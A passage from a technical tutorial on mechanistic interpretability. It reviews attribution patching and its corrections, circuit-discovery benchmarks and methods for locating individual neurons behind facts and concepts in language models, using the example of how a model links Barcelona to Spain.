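If the head produces "Spain" only from the processed stream, the researcher can replace the outputs of the early MLP layers at the city's position with those from the Beijing run. If the head then writes "China", it depends on these layers for the country. The layers may have supplied the country itself or only put the city's name into a form the head could use, so they remain candidates, and the researcher still needs to test their neurons and weights.

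## Screening many components at low cost

Activation patching takes at least one run of the model per component, which makes it hard to search through individual neurons. Researchers therefore often estimate the effect of every component first and patch only those with the largest estimates.

### Counting the runs

Kramár and colleagues compared methods on models including Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and an MLP layer of 10,240 neurons (Zhang and Wang, 2026, *When Attribution Patching Lies*). That makes 1,024 heads and 327,680 neurons, or 328,704 components, each with a separate activation at every token position. In the city prompt, only the four positions from "Barcelona" to the final colon can differ between the two runs, but a flat search would still have to test 4 × 328,704 activations, or about 1.3 million.

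A staged search might first patch the output of each layer at the four positions (128 runs). It might then patch the 33 parts of each of four layers that passed at one position (132 runs), and finally all the neurons of two MLP layers at one position each (20,480 runs).

| Search | Passes for one prompt pair | Passes for 100 prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Every head and neuron | 1,314,816 | 131 million |
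| Staged search | 20,740 | 2.1 million |
| Attribution patching, then exact tests of the top 100 | 103 | 10,300 |

Staging cuts the number of runs to about one sixty-third, but nearly all the remaining runs test neurons. Testing every neuron exactly becomes impractical with longer prompts and larger models. At a thousand runs per second, testing the 2.7 billion neuron activations of a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B would take a month for a single prompt pair.

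### Replacing the patch with a gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all these effects from three passes through the model. Let $m(a)$ be the logit difference on the Barcelona prompt as a function of one component's activation $a$, and let $a'$ be the activation that the component has on the Beijing prompt. An exact patch measures $m(a') - m(a)$. Over a small enough change, a smooth function is nearly a straight line, so the first-order Taylor expansion gives

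$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \nabla m(a)$$

The gradient $\nabla m(a)$ contains the rate at which the logit difference changes with each number in $a$. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on Barcelona and 0.5 on Beijing, and the gradient for that neuron is 0.4. Replacing the Barcelona activation with the Beijing one changes it by −1.5, so the estimated effect of the patch on the logit difference is −1.5 × 0.4 = −0.6.

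One forward pass on each prompt gives $a$ and $a'$ for every component. A backward pass from the logit difference then applies the chain rule layer by layer to compute the gradients for all activations at once. Training computes gradients for the weights in the same way, and a similar estimate can score weights instead of activations.

Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates across several prompt pairs. Averaging the signed values could make a component that helps on some prompts and hurts on others look unimportant.

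The estimate is accurate only to the extent that the straight-line assumption holds. Kramár and colleagues expect it to work better for heads and neurons than for whole layers, where a patch makes a larger change, and they suggest ordinary patching for layers. This suits a staged search, since testing layers exactly takes few runs.

For neurons, the error also depends on whether one measures the activation before or after the function $g$, because the output depends more linearly on the activation after $g$. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 35.2% before $g$ and 4.3% after it.

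The direction of the patch may also matter. For the sentences about John and Mary, Kramár and colleagues got notably worse estimates when they inserted clean activations into the counterfactual run instead of the reverse, and they had no satisfactory explanation. Patching in that direction tests which components suffice for the answer, so someone who wants to know this should check more of the list with exact patching.

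### Verifying the top of the list

After the screening, the researcher patches the components one at a time, starting with those that have the largest estimates. Kramár and colleagues call this step verification. If a component has a large estimate but no real effect, a single run reveals the error. Missing a component is a more serious error, because the researcher would find one with a large effect but a tiny estimate only after patching almost all the others.

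For this reason, Kramár and colleagues compared methods by the total number of passes needed to find and verify the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching did better than every alternative they tried, including exact patching in random order and searches by group. It was only somewhat less effective when the two pieces of text were unrelated, so its success does not seem to depend on a carefully matched counterfactual. The evidence comes from Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights and a small set of prompts, because checking the methods required computing the exact effects.

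### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which the estimate is far too small. One is when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. A small change to the query or key then barely affects the softmax output, but a patch may make a change large enough to shift the attention.

Suppose a head can attend to only two tokens, and the score of "Barcelona" is 8 higher than the other token's. The attention weight on "Barcelona" is then 0.9997, and its slope with respect to the score difference is 0.000335. If the patch reduces the difference to 0, the straight-line estimate of the drop in attention is 8 × 0.000335 ≈ 0.0027. The true drop is 0.5, almost 200 times as large.

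Their fix is to recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only from there on:

$$\hat{I} = \sum_k \big(\alpha_k^{\text{patched}} - \alpha_k^{\text{clean}}\big)\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial \alpha_k}$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the attention weight on token $k$. For queries, the calculation combines the Beijing run's queries with the Barcelona run's keys. A similar formula applies to keys. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

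The second failure occurs when a component affects the output through two routes whose effects have opposite signs. Suppose a neuron adds 2.0 to the logit difference directly but reduces it by 1.8 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10%, the estimate becomes 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true effect.

To find such components, Kramár and colleagues use GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. They add up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one, because blocking the component's own layer removes its effect. In an 11-layer model, the neuron above would get an estimate of 0 with its own layer blocked, 2.0 with the later layer blocked, and 0.02 with each of the other nine blocked. Its score would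 be 2.18 / 10 = 0.218. This is close to 0.2 only by coincidence, but the neuron is no longer near the bottom of the list.

In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst missed neurons on the city prompt. For the three most significant ones, the direct effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect. The first two fit well with the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancel. The third has no direct effect, so any cancellation must be between indirect routes.

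Attribution patching with both fixes is called AtP\*, and Kramár and colleagues recommend it for single prompt pairs. Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, so GradDrop is less useful when averaging over many pairs. For such averages, they recommend only the softmax fix for attention and the plain estimate for neurons.

### Testing components in groups

Researchers can also reduce the number of runs without using gradients, by patching many components together. In Kramár and colleagues' Blocks method, the researcher randomly assigns components to groups, patches each group, and then tests individual components, starting with those in the groups that had the largest effects. Larger groups take fewer runs to rank but more runs to search.

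The Hierarchical method repeatedly splits groups of components into smaller groups. If only one of $N$ components had an effect and each group were split into $B$ parts, finding it would take about $B \log_B N$ runs, which is smallest when $B = 3$. With the 1.3 million activations in the Pythia-2.8B example, the search would take 39 runs, three at each of 13 levels. In real models, many components have effects, so the search has to follow many branches.

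A third method, subsampling, patches random subsets. Each subset contains any given component with a probability of, say, 1%, and the component's estimated effect is

$$\hat{I}(c) = \bar{I}_{\text{with } c} - \bar{I}_{\text{without } c}$$

that is, the average effect of the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't. Every run provides information about every component, and each run can use a different prompt pair. If components interact in pairs, the estimate is off by the sum of the component's interactions times the inclusion probability, which is a reason to keep subsets small.

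When exact tests take too many runs and gradients may be unreliable, as with layers on a very long prompt, Kramár and colleagues suggest using Blocks for a single prompt pair and subsampling for many pairs.

### Bounding what the screening missed

Subsampling can also limit how large a missed effect could be. After choosing the top components by AtP\*, the researcher patches random subsets and asks, for each component left out, whether its effect could be as large as some threshold $\theta$. The test statistic is

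$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar{I}_{\text{with}} - \bar{I}_{\text{without}}|}{\sqrt{s_{\text{with}}^2/n_{\text{with}} + s_{\text{without}}^2/n_{\text{without}}}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the measured effects and $n$ the number of subsets. If the two averages differ by 0.03 and the denominator is 0.01, then with many subsets an effect of 0.054 or more can be ruled out at 99% confidence. The smallest threshold that passes this test for every remaining component is the bound.

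Kramár and colleagues used this method to put an upper bound on the effects of components outside the top 1,024. In one case where a large effect had been missed, the bound fell to the size of that effect fairly early in the sampling. In another case with no large missed effect, the bound kept falling as they added samples. For many prompt pairs, computing the bound took far less computation than verifying 1,024 components on each pair. The bound assumes that effects are approximately additive and that measurements are roughly normally distributed, so strong interactions between components could make it too low.

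### Errors from the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the layers after the component. Writing $\delta = a' - a$ for the change and $\hat\Delta$ for the first-order estimate, they extend the Taylor expansion by one term:

$$m(a + \delta) - m(a) = \underbrace{\nabla m(a) \cdot \delta}_{\hat\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

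The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the logit difference with respect to the activation, so it reflects everything that later layers do with that activation. In three models, this network-level curvature was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own function $g$, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%.

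They conclude that fixes such as AtP\*, which they call local, do not account for the main error. In Pythia-410M, the median error for heads was 4.4% with attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP\* and 1.0% with the second-order term. But they had to write their own version of AtP\*, and they describe GradDrop as suppressing components whose activation region changes, whereas the original blocks one layer at a time. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the original method.

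Computing the second-order term does not require the whole matrix $H$. Differentiating the gradient again in the direction $\delta$ gives the product $H\delta$ directly. In the tests, this took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as attribution patching. The same term gives a reliability score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

A score near 0 means the correction is small relative to the estimate, and a score of 1 means it is as large as the estimate. In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 detects repeated names in the John and Mary sentences. Its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest, but attribution patching estimated 0.174, which ranked 27th. The second-order term raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The score of 1.32 clearly indicated that the first estimate was unreliable, but the corrected estimate was still only about half the true effect.

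One correction is not enough when the change is large. In the saturated head above, the second-order term raises the estimated drop in attention from 0.003 to 0.013, but the true drop is 0.5. The score of 4 would flag this head, though the correction would not fix the estimate. For such cases, Zhang and Wang split the change into $K$ equal steps and recalculate both terms at each step. In theory, the bound on the remaining error shrinks as $1/K^2$.

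### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients follow the same path but use only first derivatives:

$$\text{IG} = \int_0^1 \delta \cdot \nabla m(a + t\delta)\, dt$$

If only one component moves along the path, this integral equals the exact patching effect. In practice, one approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a few points. For the saturated head, four slopes, taken at score differences of 7, 5, 3 and 1, give an estimated drop of 0.499.

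Integrated gradients need a separate path for each component to estimate the effect of patching it alone. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten points per head take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which is more passes than patching each head exactly. Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 GPU-days for one of their tasks. Integrated gradients become practical for screening when all activations move along one path together, because ten points then take ten passes however many components there are. But the result includes interactions between components, so it no longer estimates the effect of patching one alone.

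### How much the corrections help

Zhang and Wang report that one second-order correction reduced the error for attention heads by 72% to 90%. Those figures describe median errors over all heads, most of which have little effect. The following errors cover only the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
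|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, John and Mary | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

With five steps, the correction works very well for the name task in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-410M, one step more than doubles the error, and five steps reduce it only slightly. Errors remain large on factual prompts, where someone tracing Barcelona would most need the correction. These factual tests replaced one token with a random one, which may be a bigger change than swapping two cities. When landmarks were swapped instead, the correction cut the mean error across heads by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M.

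Using more points should bring the error of integrated gradients close to zero, but for Pythia-410M on the name task, the error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. So some of the measured error probably has a cause other than curvature.

Zhang and Wang propose to save computation by screening all components, flagging those with a high reliability score and correcting only these. In GPT-2 small, correcting heads with a score above 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the stated computation. But the score includes the second-order term, so anyone who has calculated that term exactly for every head can add the correction without extra computation. Flagging saves computation only if the flagged components then get a more computationally intensive treatment, such as several steps or an exact patch.

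The score is also a rough guide. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. The same threshold flagged 40% of components in this test and 7% in another test of the same model.

There is a further difficulty with computing all the corrections together, as an appendix describes. If $\delta$ contains the changes to every head, the share of head $i$ in the joint product is

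$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\, \delta_j$$

This includes interactions with all the other heads, whereas patching head $i$ alone involves only the term $j = i$. Isolating that term takes a separate calculation for each head, so the short running times may not apply.

Exact measurements of a few components can also correct the estimates for the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observed that on a single prompt many errors have the same sign. They patch a small sample from across the ranking, take the median error and add it to every estimate they did not check. They use the rest of the budget to verify the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the mean error by 17% to 26% compared with using the whole budget for verification. Adding the same number to all the unchecked estimates doesn't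 change their signed order, so it improves estimates of effect size more than it helps to find missed neurons.

Each component's error tends to recur across prompts of the same kind. On factual prompts, learning a correction for each component reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79%. According to the paper's projections, the correction saves computation only in analyses of at least a few thousand prompts.

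### Scoring connections

The same estimate works for a connection between two components. Let $\Delta r_u$ be the change in what sender $u$ writes to the residual stream between the two prompts, and $g_v$ the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the stream as receiver $v$ reads it. Then

$$\hat{I}(u \to v) = \Delta r_u \cdot g_v$$

Edge attribution patching scores each connection between two components by taking the dot product of two factors. Each factor depends on only one of the components, so three passes through the network are enough to compute the factors for every connection.

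Exact tests of connections take far longer than approximate ones. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated circuit discovery with the ACDC algorithm, which replaces each connection's value in turn with its counterfactual value and keeps the replacement if the output hardly changes. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections if each MLP layer counts as one component, and ACDC must run the model for each one it tests. Zhang and Wang used edge attribution patching to score all 32,491 on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds.

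There are still too many connections between individual neurons to list comfortably. By a formula from Kramár and colleagues, scoring every pair of neurons in different layers of Pythia-2.8B would produce 31 times as many numbers as there are weights in its MLP layers. Scoring connections does make GradDrop less necessary, because cancelling routes appear as separate connections with opposite signs.

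### Results on a common benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, from 2025, tests whether the highest-scoring connections work together as a circuit. Its circuit track uses four models and four kinds of task: the sentences about John and Mary, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions with the answer in the prompt, and school science questions. For each method, the benchmark keeps the top connections at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and gives everything else its counterfactual value. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in model $N$ as

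$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m(\emptyset)$ is the logit difference with nothing kept. If the full model gives +5, the empty circuit −3 and the circuit +3, then $f$ = 6/8 = 0.75. A circuit that omits heads working against the right answer might reach +9, which gives $f$ = 1.5.

Two metrics summarize $f$ across the sizes. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of $f$ against size, so higher is better and an $f$ of 1.5 counts as a success. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so 0 is best and an $f$ of 1.5 worsens the score because the circuit differs from the model. CMD is the more useful metric for explaining how the model behaves.

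The shared task invited new methods and scored them on hidden test data. The table gives results for GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-0.5B on the name task, and for Qwen on multiple-choice questions, in that order:

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | not reported | 0.75 / 0.72 / 0.73 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.28 / 0.30 / 0.38 | not reported |
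| Edge attribution patching | 1.20 / 0.26 / 0.85 | 0.03 / 0.15 / 0.07 |
| Same, integrated gradients over inputs | 1.85 / 1.63 / 1.16 | 0.03 / 0.02 / 0.08 |
| Same, integrated gradients over activations | 1.82 / 1.63 / 0.77 | 0.03 / 0.01 / 0.05 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 2.30 / 1.21 / 0.85 | not reported |
| Connections with a stable sign | 1.89 / 1.71 / 1.04 | 0.02 / 0.01 / 0.08 |
| Four methods combined | 2.43 / 1.88 / 1.19 | 0.03 / 0.02 / 0.04 |

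All the edge methods do far better than random circuits on CMD. Integrated gradients help a lot where plain edge attribution does badly, as in Qwen on the name task. Scoring whole components does poorly here, probably because keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing edges. But for Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions, scoring whole components with integrated gradients gave a higher CPR than scoring edges (1.87 against 1.05).

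Exact patching of each connection does not always produce the best circuit. In Qwen on the name task, integrated gradients had a CPR of 1.63, against 1.21 for exact patching. Exact patching measures the effect of one connection while the rest of the model is intact, but a circuit has to work with most of the model replaced. A more accurate estimate of individual effects may therefore not improve the circuit.

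Zhang and Wang report that the multi-step correction found better circuits than plain edge attribution and integrated gradients over inputs, on both metrics, in five of six combinations of model and task. In the sixth, Gemma-2-2B on the name task, its CPR was 2.15, compared with 3.29 for integrated gradients.

The combined method averages the three edge attribution variants with a fourth method that learns which connections to remove. Its CPR was 31%, 15% and 3% higher than the best single variant's in the three settings. On GPT-2, the learned removal reached 2.37 without the averaging, so it may account for most of the gain. On Qwen's name task, averaging the three variants was enough to reach 1.88. CMD hardly changed. Arad and colleagues did not compare how much computation the methods needed.

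Another team kept only connections whose scores had the same sign across resampled training data. This gave some of the best (lowest) CMD values, but for Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions it did worse than plain edge attribution, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is best overall. The benchmark's prompts about which country a city is in appear only in its other track, which compares ways of finding directions for a concept. Its circuit scores are therefore weak evidence about which method would best find the components that link Barcelona to Spain.

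## Finding single neurons

The search so far has narrowed the candidates to a few MLP layers, such as layer 8 at the position of "Barcelona", and each contains thousands of neurons. Whether searching them is worthwhile depends on what a single neuron can store.

### An MLP layer as a memory

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed that each neuron in a feed-forward layer is an entry in a memory. The neuron's input weights are the key, and its output weights $v_i$ are the value. The layer's output is the sum $\sum_i n_i v_i$, where the activation $n_i$ measures how well the key matches the text.

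Earlier neural memories use a softmax to make the strengths of all matches add up to one, so a stronger match for one entry means weaker matches for the others. An MLP layer has no such step, so hundreds of entries can respond strongly at once.

To read a value as words, we multiply it by the model's output matrix:

$$p_i = \text{softmax}(v_i\, W_U)$$

If the highest-scoring words are "Spain", "Madrid" and "Spanish", the neuron makes the model more likely to predict these words when it is active. A larger activation makes the distribution more concentrated but doesn't change the order of the words. In some models the activation can also be negative, which makes the top words less likely, so it helps to read both ends of the list. Like the logit lens, this method works poorly for early layers.

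Geva and colleagues tested both halves of the idea on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they found the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most and asked graduate students to identify patterns that occurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Neurons in lower layers mostly responded to wording, such as text ending in "substitutes", while those in upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows.

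The match between keys and values was much weaker. In the first ten layers, a neuron's top word almost never matched the word that followed its strongest trigger. The rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. In one clear case, a neuron's top word, "part", followed 46 of its 50 strongest triggers.

A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's top word was not the top word of any of its neurons. So although the memory view describes the layer's arithmetic well, it doesn't imply that one entry holds one fact.

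### Ways to rank neurons

The simplest way to rank neurons is by their activation on prompts about the concept. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) used this ranking as a baseline and found that it mostly selected neurons that are active on everything. These neurons' average activation was 2.47 on text that expressed the fact and 2.24 on random text. Comparing the Barcelona and Beijing prompts removes such neurons. But the comparison still ignores each neuron's output vector, so a neuron can rank high without affecting the answer.

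Sparse probing trains a probe that can use only a few neurons. Given a limit of $k$, it looks for a set of neurons $S$ and weights $a_u$ such that

$$p(\text{concept}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{u \in S} a_u\, n_u\Big), \qquad |S| \le k$$

predicts whether a text involves the concept, where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. With $k = 1$, one can test every neuron. A layer of 10,000 neurons has about 167 billion sets of three, so for larger $k$ one first keeps the neurons whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept. If accuracy is high at $k = 1$ and barely rises afterwards, a single neuron tracks the concept. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, credits probing, including work by Gurnee and colleagues in 2023, with identifying many features of the surrounding text.

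A sparse probe shares the main weakness of other probes, since the model may not use the neurons the probe selects. The probe can also leave out a neuron that matters if another neuron carries the same information. The results also depend on the choice of texts. A neuron that fires for both Spain and program code will look specific to Spain if none of the texts contain code.

Gradient attribution estimates how much each neuron affects the answer, so it avoids selecting neurons that are merely active. But it can miss neurons whose effects saturate or cancel. If the score is the probability of "Spain" on one prompt, without a counterfactual, the method also doesn't separate neurons that supply the country from neurons that only help the model predict that a country comes next.

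If the search has already found a head that reads from "Barcelona", one can instead rank neurons by what they contribute through that head. Suppose the head at the last position attends to the city with weight $\alpha$. Leaving out normalization, neuron $u$ at the city's position contributes

$$C(u) = \alpha\, n_u \big(w^{\text{out}}_u W_V W_O\big) \cdot \big(w_{\text{Spain}} - w_{\text{China}}\big)$$

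to the logit difference. This can identify a neuron that writes the country in a form that only the head can use, which reading its output vector as words would miss. However, it leaves out neurons that act through a later MLP layer, through another head or by changing where the head attends.

The connection between heads and neurons can also be traced in the other direction. Gibson studied six heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that average over much of the preceding text. By combining the heads' weights with a neuron's input weights, he calculated how much each word in the vocabulary would raise or lower the neuron's activation. One neuron separated British from American English, with "favour", "BBC" and "centre" at one end and "favor", "Texas" and "center" at the other. The method needs only the weights and one sample text, used to estimate how the heads normalize their attention.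 It relies on the heads' attention varying little with content, so it would not work for a head that picks out the city.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues used gradient attribution to look for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT-base, a model trained to fill in blanks, with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons. They had 27,738 facts and almost nine phrasings per fact on average. For each fact, the procedure was:

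1. Write several prompts that express the fact in different words and leave the answer blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank.
2. Score every neuron at the blank by its effect on the right answer's probability, using integrated gradients with 20 steps from zero to the neuron's actual activation.
3. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score at least 20% of the highest score.
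4. Keep only the neurons that pass in a large enough share of the prompts.

The fourth step should remove neurons that respond to one particular phrasing. The share started at 70%, and Dai and colleagues adjusted it for each relation until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The average of 4.13 is therefore largely a result of this adjustment, not evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

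The interventions provide better evidence. The baseline in this table selects neurons by activation and then filters them in the same way.

| Measurement | Attribution | Activation baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the right answer's probability, activations set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the right answer's probability, activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
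| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |

The percentages are relative, so an average drop would lower a probability from 0.50 to about 0.35. That is a substantial effect for four neurons out of 36,864, but the model would often still give the right answer.

In another test, on text from the web, the neurons averaged an activation of 0.485 when the text contained both the subject and the answer, and 0.019 when it contained only the subject. But Dai and colleagues blanked out the answer in the first group and a random word in the second. A neuron that fires whenever the missing word is a city would pass this test even if it had no link to Dublin.

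They also set the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero for a whole relation. For places of birth, perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the answer, rose from 1,450 to 2,996, while for other relations it rose by only 1.1%. The model hardly knew the places of birth to begin with, as the starting value of 1,450 shows, so the apparent selectivity is less convincing. For citizenship, which the model predicted much better, perplexity rose by 37%.

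Wang, Chen and colleagues later used knowledge neurons to study reasoning. In *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, they report that models sometimes fail to recall a needed fact and take a shortcut instead, and that strengthening recall improves reasoning.

### Knowledge or word patterns

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same procedure to grammar. They used sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" must agree with a noun, and found two neurons in BERT, one for singular and one for plural. The plural neuron appeared for every determiner-noun pair with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron appeared for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% of pairs with "that". These neurons were in the same top layers as the neurons for facts, and their scores were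 about as concentrated as the scores for facts.

Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including words such as "several" that were not part of the search. It also made "scattered" less likely. That word tends to occur before plural nouns, but grammar doesn't require it to ("scattered rioting" is correct), which suggests that the neuron's activity reflects how often words occur together rather than the grammatical rule. Suppressing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in only 1.66% to 47.86% of cases.

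Niu and colleagues conclude from this that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. Their results show that finding a few high-scoring neurons is not evidence of a stored fact, because the procedure also finds them for grammar. The neurons' weak effect on the model's choices could mean either that they store no knowledge or that they hold one part of an association that many other neurons support.

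The two sets of results are compatible, because four neurons can change the probability of an answer by 30% and still rarely determine which answer the model gives. Whether a tendency to say "Spain" after "Barcelona" counts as knowledge is partly a matter of definition, and someone searching for the association doesn't have to settle it. They do need to know whether a neuron responds to the city or to a particular string of words. They can test this by describing the city without naming it, for example as the home of the Sagrada Família, and checking whether the neuron still contributes to "Spain".

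Where Dai and colleagues searched may also explain why they found their neurons near the top of the network, whereas Meng and colleagues traced facts to the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. Dai and colleagues examined only neurons at the blank, where the model produces the answer, while the middle-layer effect occurred at the subject. Neurons at the blank may promote an answer that the model has already retrieved elsewhere. This explanation is uncertain because the two models also differ.

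### An attempt to explain the lookup

Finding the neurons involved does not explain how they turn a name into a fact. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain this for one narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays. They wanted to understand how a model recalls facts stored in superposition.

They simplified the problem until only five MLP layers of a pretrained language model were left. The input was the sum of the vectors for the tokens of an athlete's name, and a linear map could read the athlete's sport from the output vector. These layers gave the correct sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. The team therefore knew what this small part of the model computed, and they ruled out some simple hypotheses about how its neurons did it, but they judged that they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the computation.

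A likely reason is that the five layers act as a lookup table, and nothing in the tokens "Michael" and "Jordan" implies basketball. When a network applies a general rule, its intermediate steps often correspond to something a person could name. A lookup table has no such rule, so the intermediate layers can take any values that lead to the right sports, and each neuron may help with many unrelated athletes. For Barcelona, one can therefore realistically look for neurons that contribute to "Spain", but may not be able to say what each one does.

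### Using heads to narrow the list

*From Heads to Neurons*, whose search for heads came up earlier, uses those heads to rank neurons in two models that process images and text. The experimenters disrupt a head by replacing its output with the average of the other heads in its layer, and its importance is the resulting loss in performance. For each neuron at the last token, they calculate the direct contribution to the right answer, $c_u = n_u\, w^{\text{out}}_u \cdot w_{\text{answer}}$. They then disrupt each important head in turn and record how much this contribution falls:

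$$I(u) = \sum_h \omega_h\, \overline{\max\big(0,\; c_u - c_u^{(h)}\big)}$$

Here $c_u^{(h)}$ is the contribution when head $h$ is disrupted, the bar denotes an average over examples, and $\omega_h$ is the head's share of the total importance. One run per disrupted head gives the scores for all neurons.

*From Heads to Neurons* tests the ranking by switching off the top 1% of neurons, about 3,500 in LLaVA, on images not used in the search. The table gives the relative loss of accuracy, in percent, on questions about images.

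| Ranking | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.85 | 2.45 |
| Average activation | 6.82 | 22.05 |
| Direct logit attribution | 7.40 | 9.80 |
| Patching groups of neurons | 18.00 | 20.05 |
| Gradient-based attribution | 20.80 | 24.50 |
| Head-guided, random heads | 9.70 | 13.00 |
| Head-guided, important heads | 27.30 | 36.50 |

Choosing the right heads almost tripled the loss in both models, so the heads help identify neurons that matter. The paper reports similar gains for captions, matching images with text, and reading text in images. The last comparison is doubtful because three baselines have exactly the same values in both models.

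However, disrupting a head can change only the neurons that compute after it. The method therefore finds neurons that use the heads' output, and would miss neurons at "Barcelona" that supply the country to a head. The neurons it finds may also be quite general. Those shared by several tasks had larger effects than those specific to one, and some of the loss from switching off thousands of neurons may come from damage to abilities that every task needs.

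### Starting from a broad concept

In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) search for concepts such as hate speech or gender instead of single facts. They average the last-layer activations of 2,000 example texts into one concept vector and feed it to GPT-2 large as if it were an input token. They then remove each neuron in turn and add up the absolute changes in the log probabilities of a list of words for the concept. Because one vector stands for all the examples, the number of tests doesn't grow with the number of texts. But the method feeds a last-layer vector into the first layer, which normally receives vectors in a different format, and reads each layer's output without running the layers above it.

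The result for hate speech is less convincing than it looks. With the top ten neurons switched off, the correct last word of ten hateful sentences had an average probability of 0.000005, compared with 0.007 to 0.99 when neurons found by other methods were switched off. Guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give 0.00002, so the model did worse than chance. This suggests that removing these neurons may have broken the model in general. Kavuri and colleagues did not test neutral sentences or random neurons, which would have shown whether it did.

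The gender test has a better built-in control. The model had to predict the gender of the person in a short biography, and the experimenters switched off neurons for each gender separately:

| Neurons switched off | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| 1 male | 69.2% | 98.6% |
| 11 male | 5.0% | 99.2% |
| 1 female | 97.6% | 13.9% |
| 11 female | 96.5% | 2.9% |

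Here a single neuron has a large effect, and only on one gender. But the score compares the total probability of masculine and feminine words, so a neuron that just makes "she" more likely would produce the same result. According to an appendix to the paper, such neurons seem to connect gender with pronouns and do not just store bias. In a separate test on 561 sentence pairs from an Indian context, removing 11 male neurons reduced the preference for the stereotypical sentence from 61.3% to 50.3%. A model that no longer responded to the content of the sentences would also score about 50%.

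### Linking neurons across layers

A concept may depend on a chain of neurons in different layers. Kwon, Lee and Choi, in *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), trace such chains in image classifiers, where a neuron usually means one channel of a layer. They start from neurons whose activation on an image is in the top 1% across all images, then look for neurons in the next layer that pass two tests:

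- When the first neuron is set to zero, the activation of the second falls by an unusually large amount.
- The images that activate the first neuron most overlap with those that activate the second by more than the average amount.

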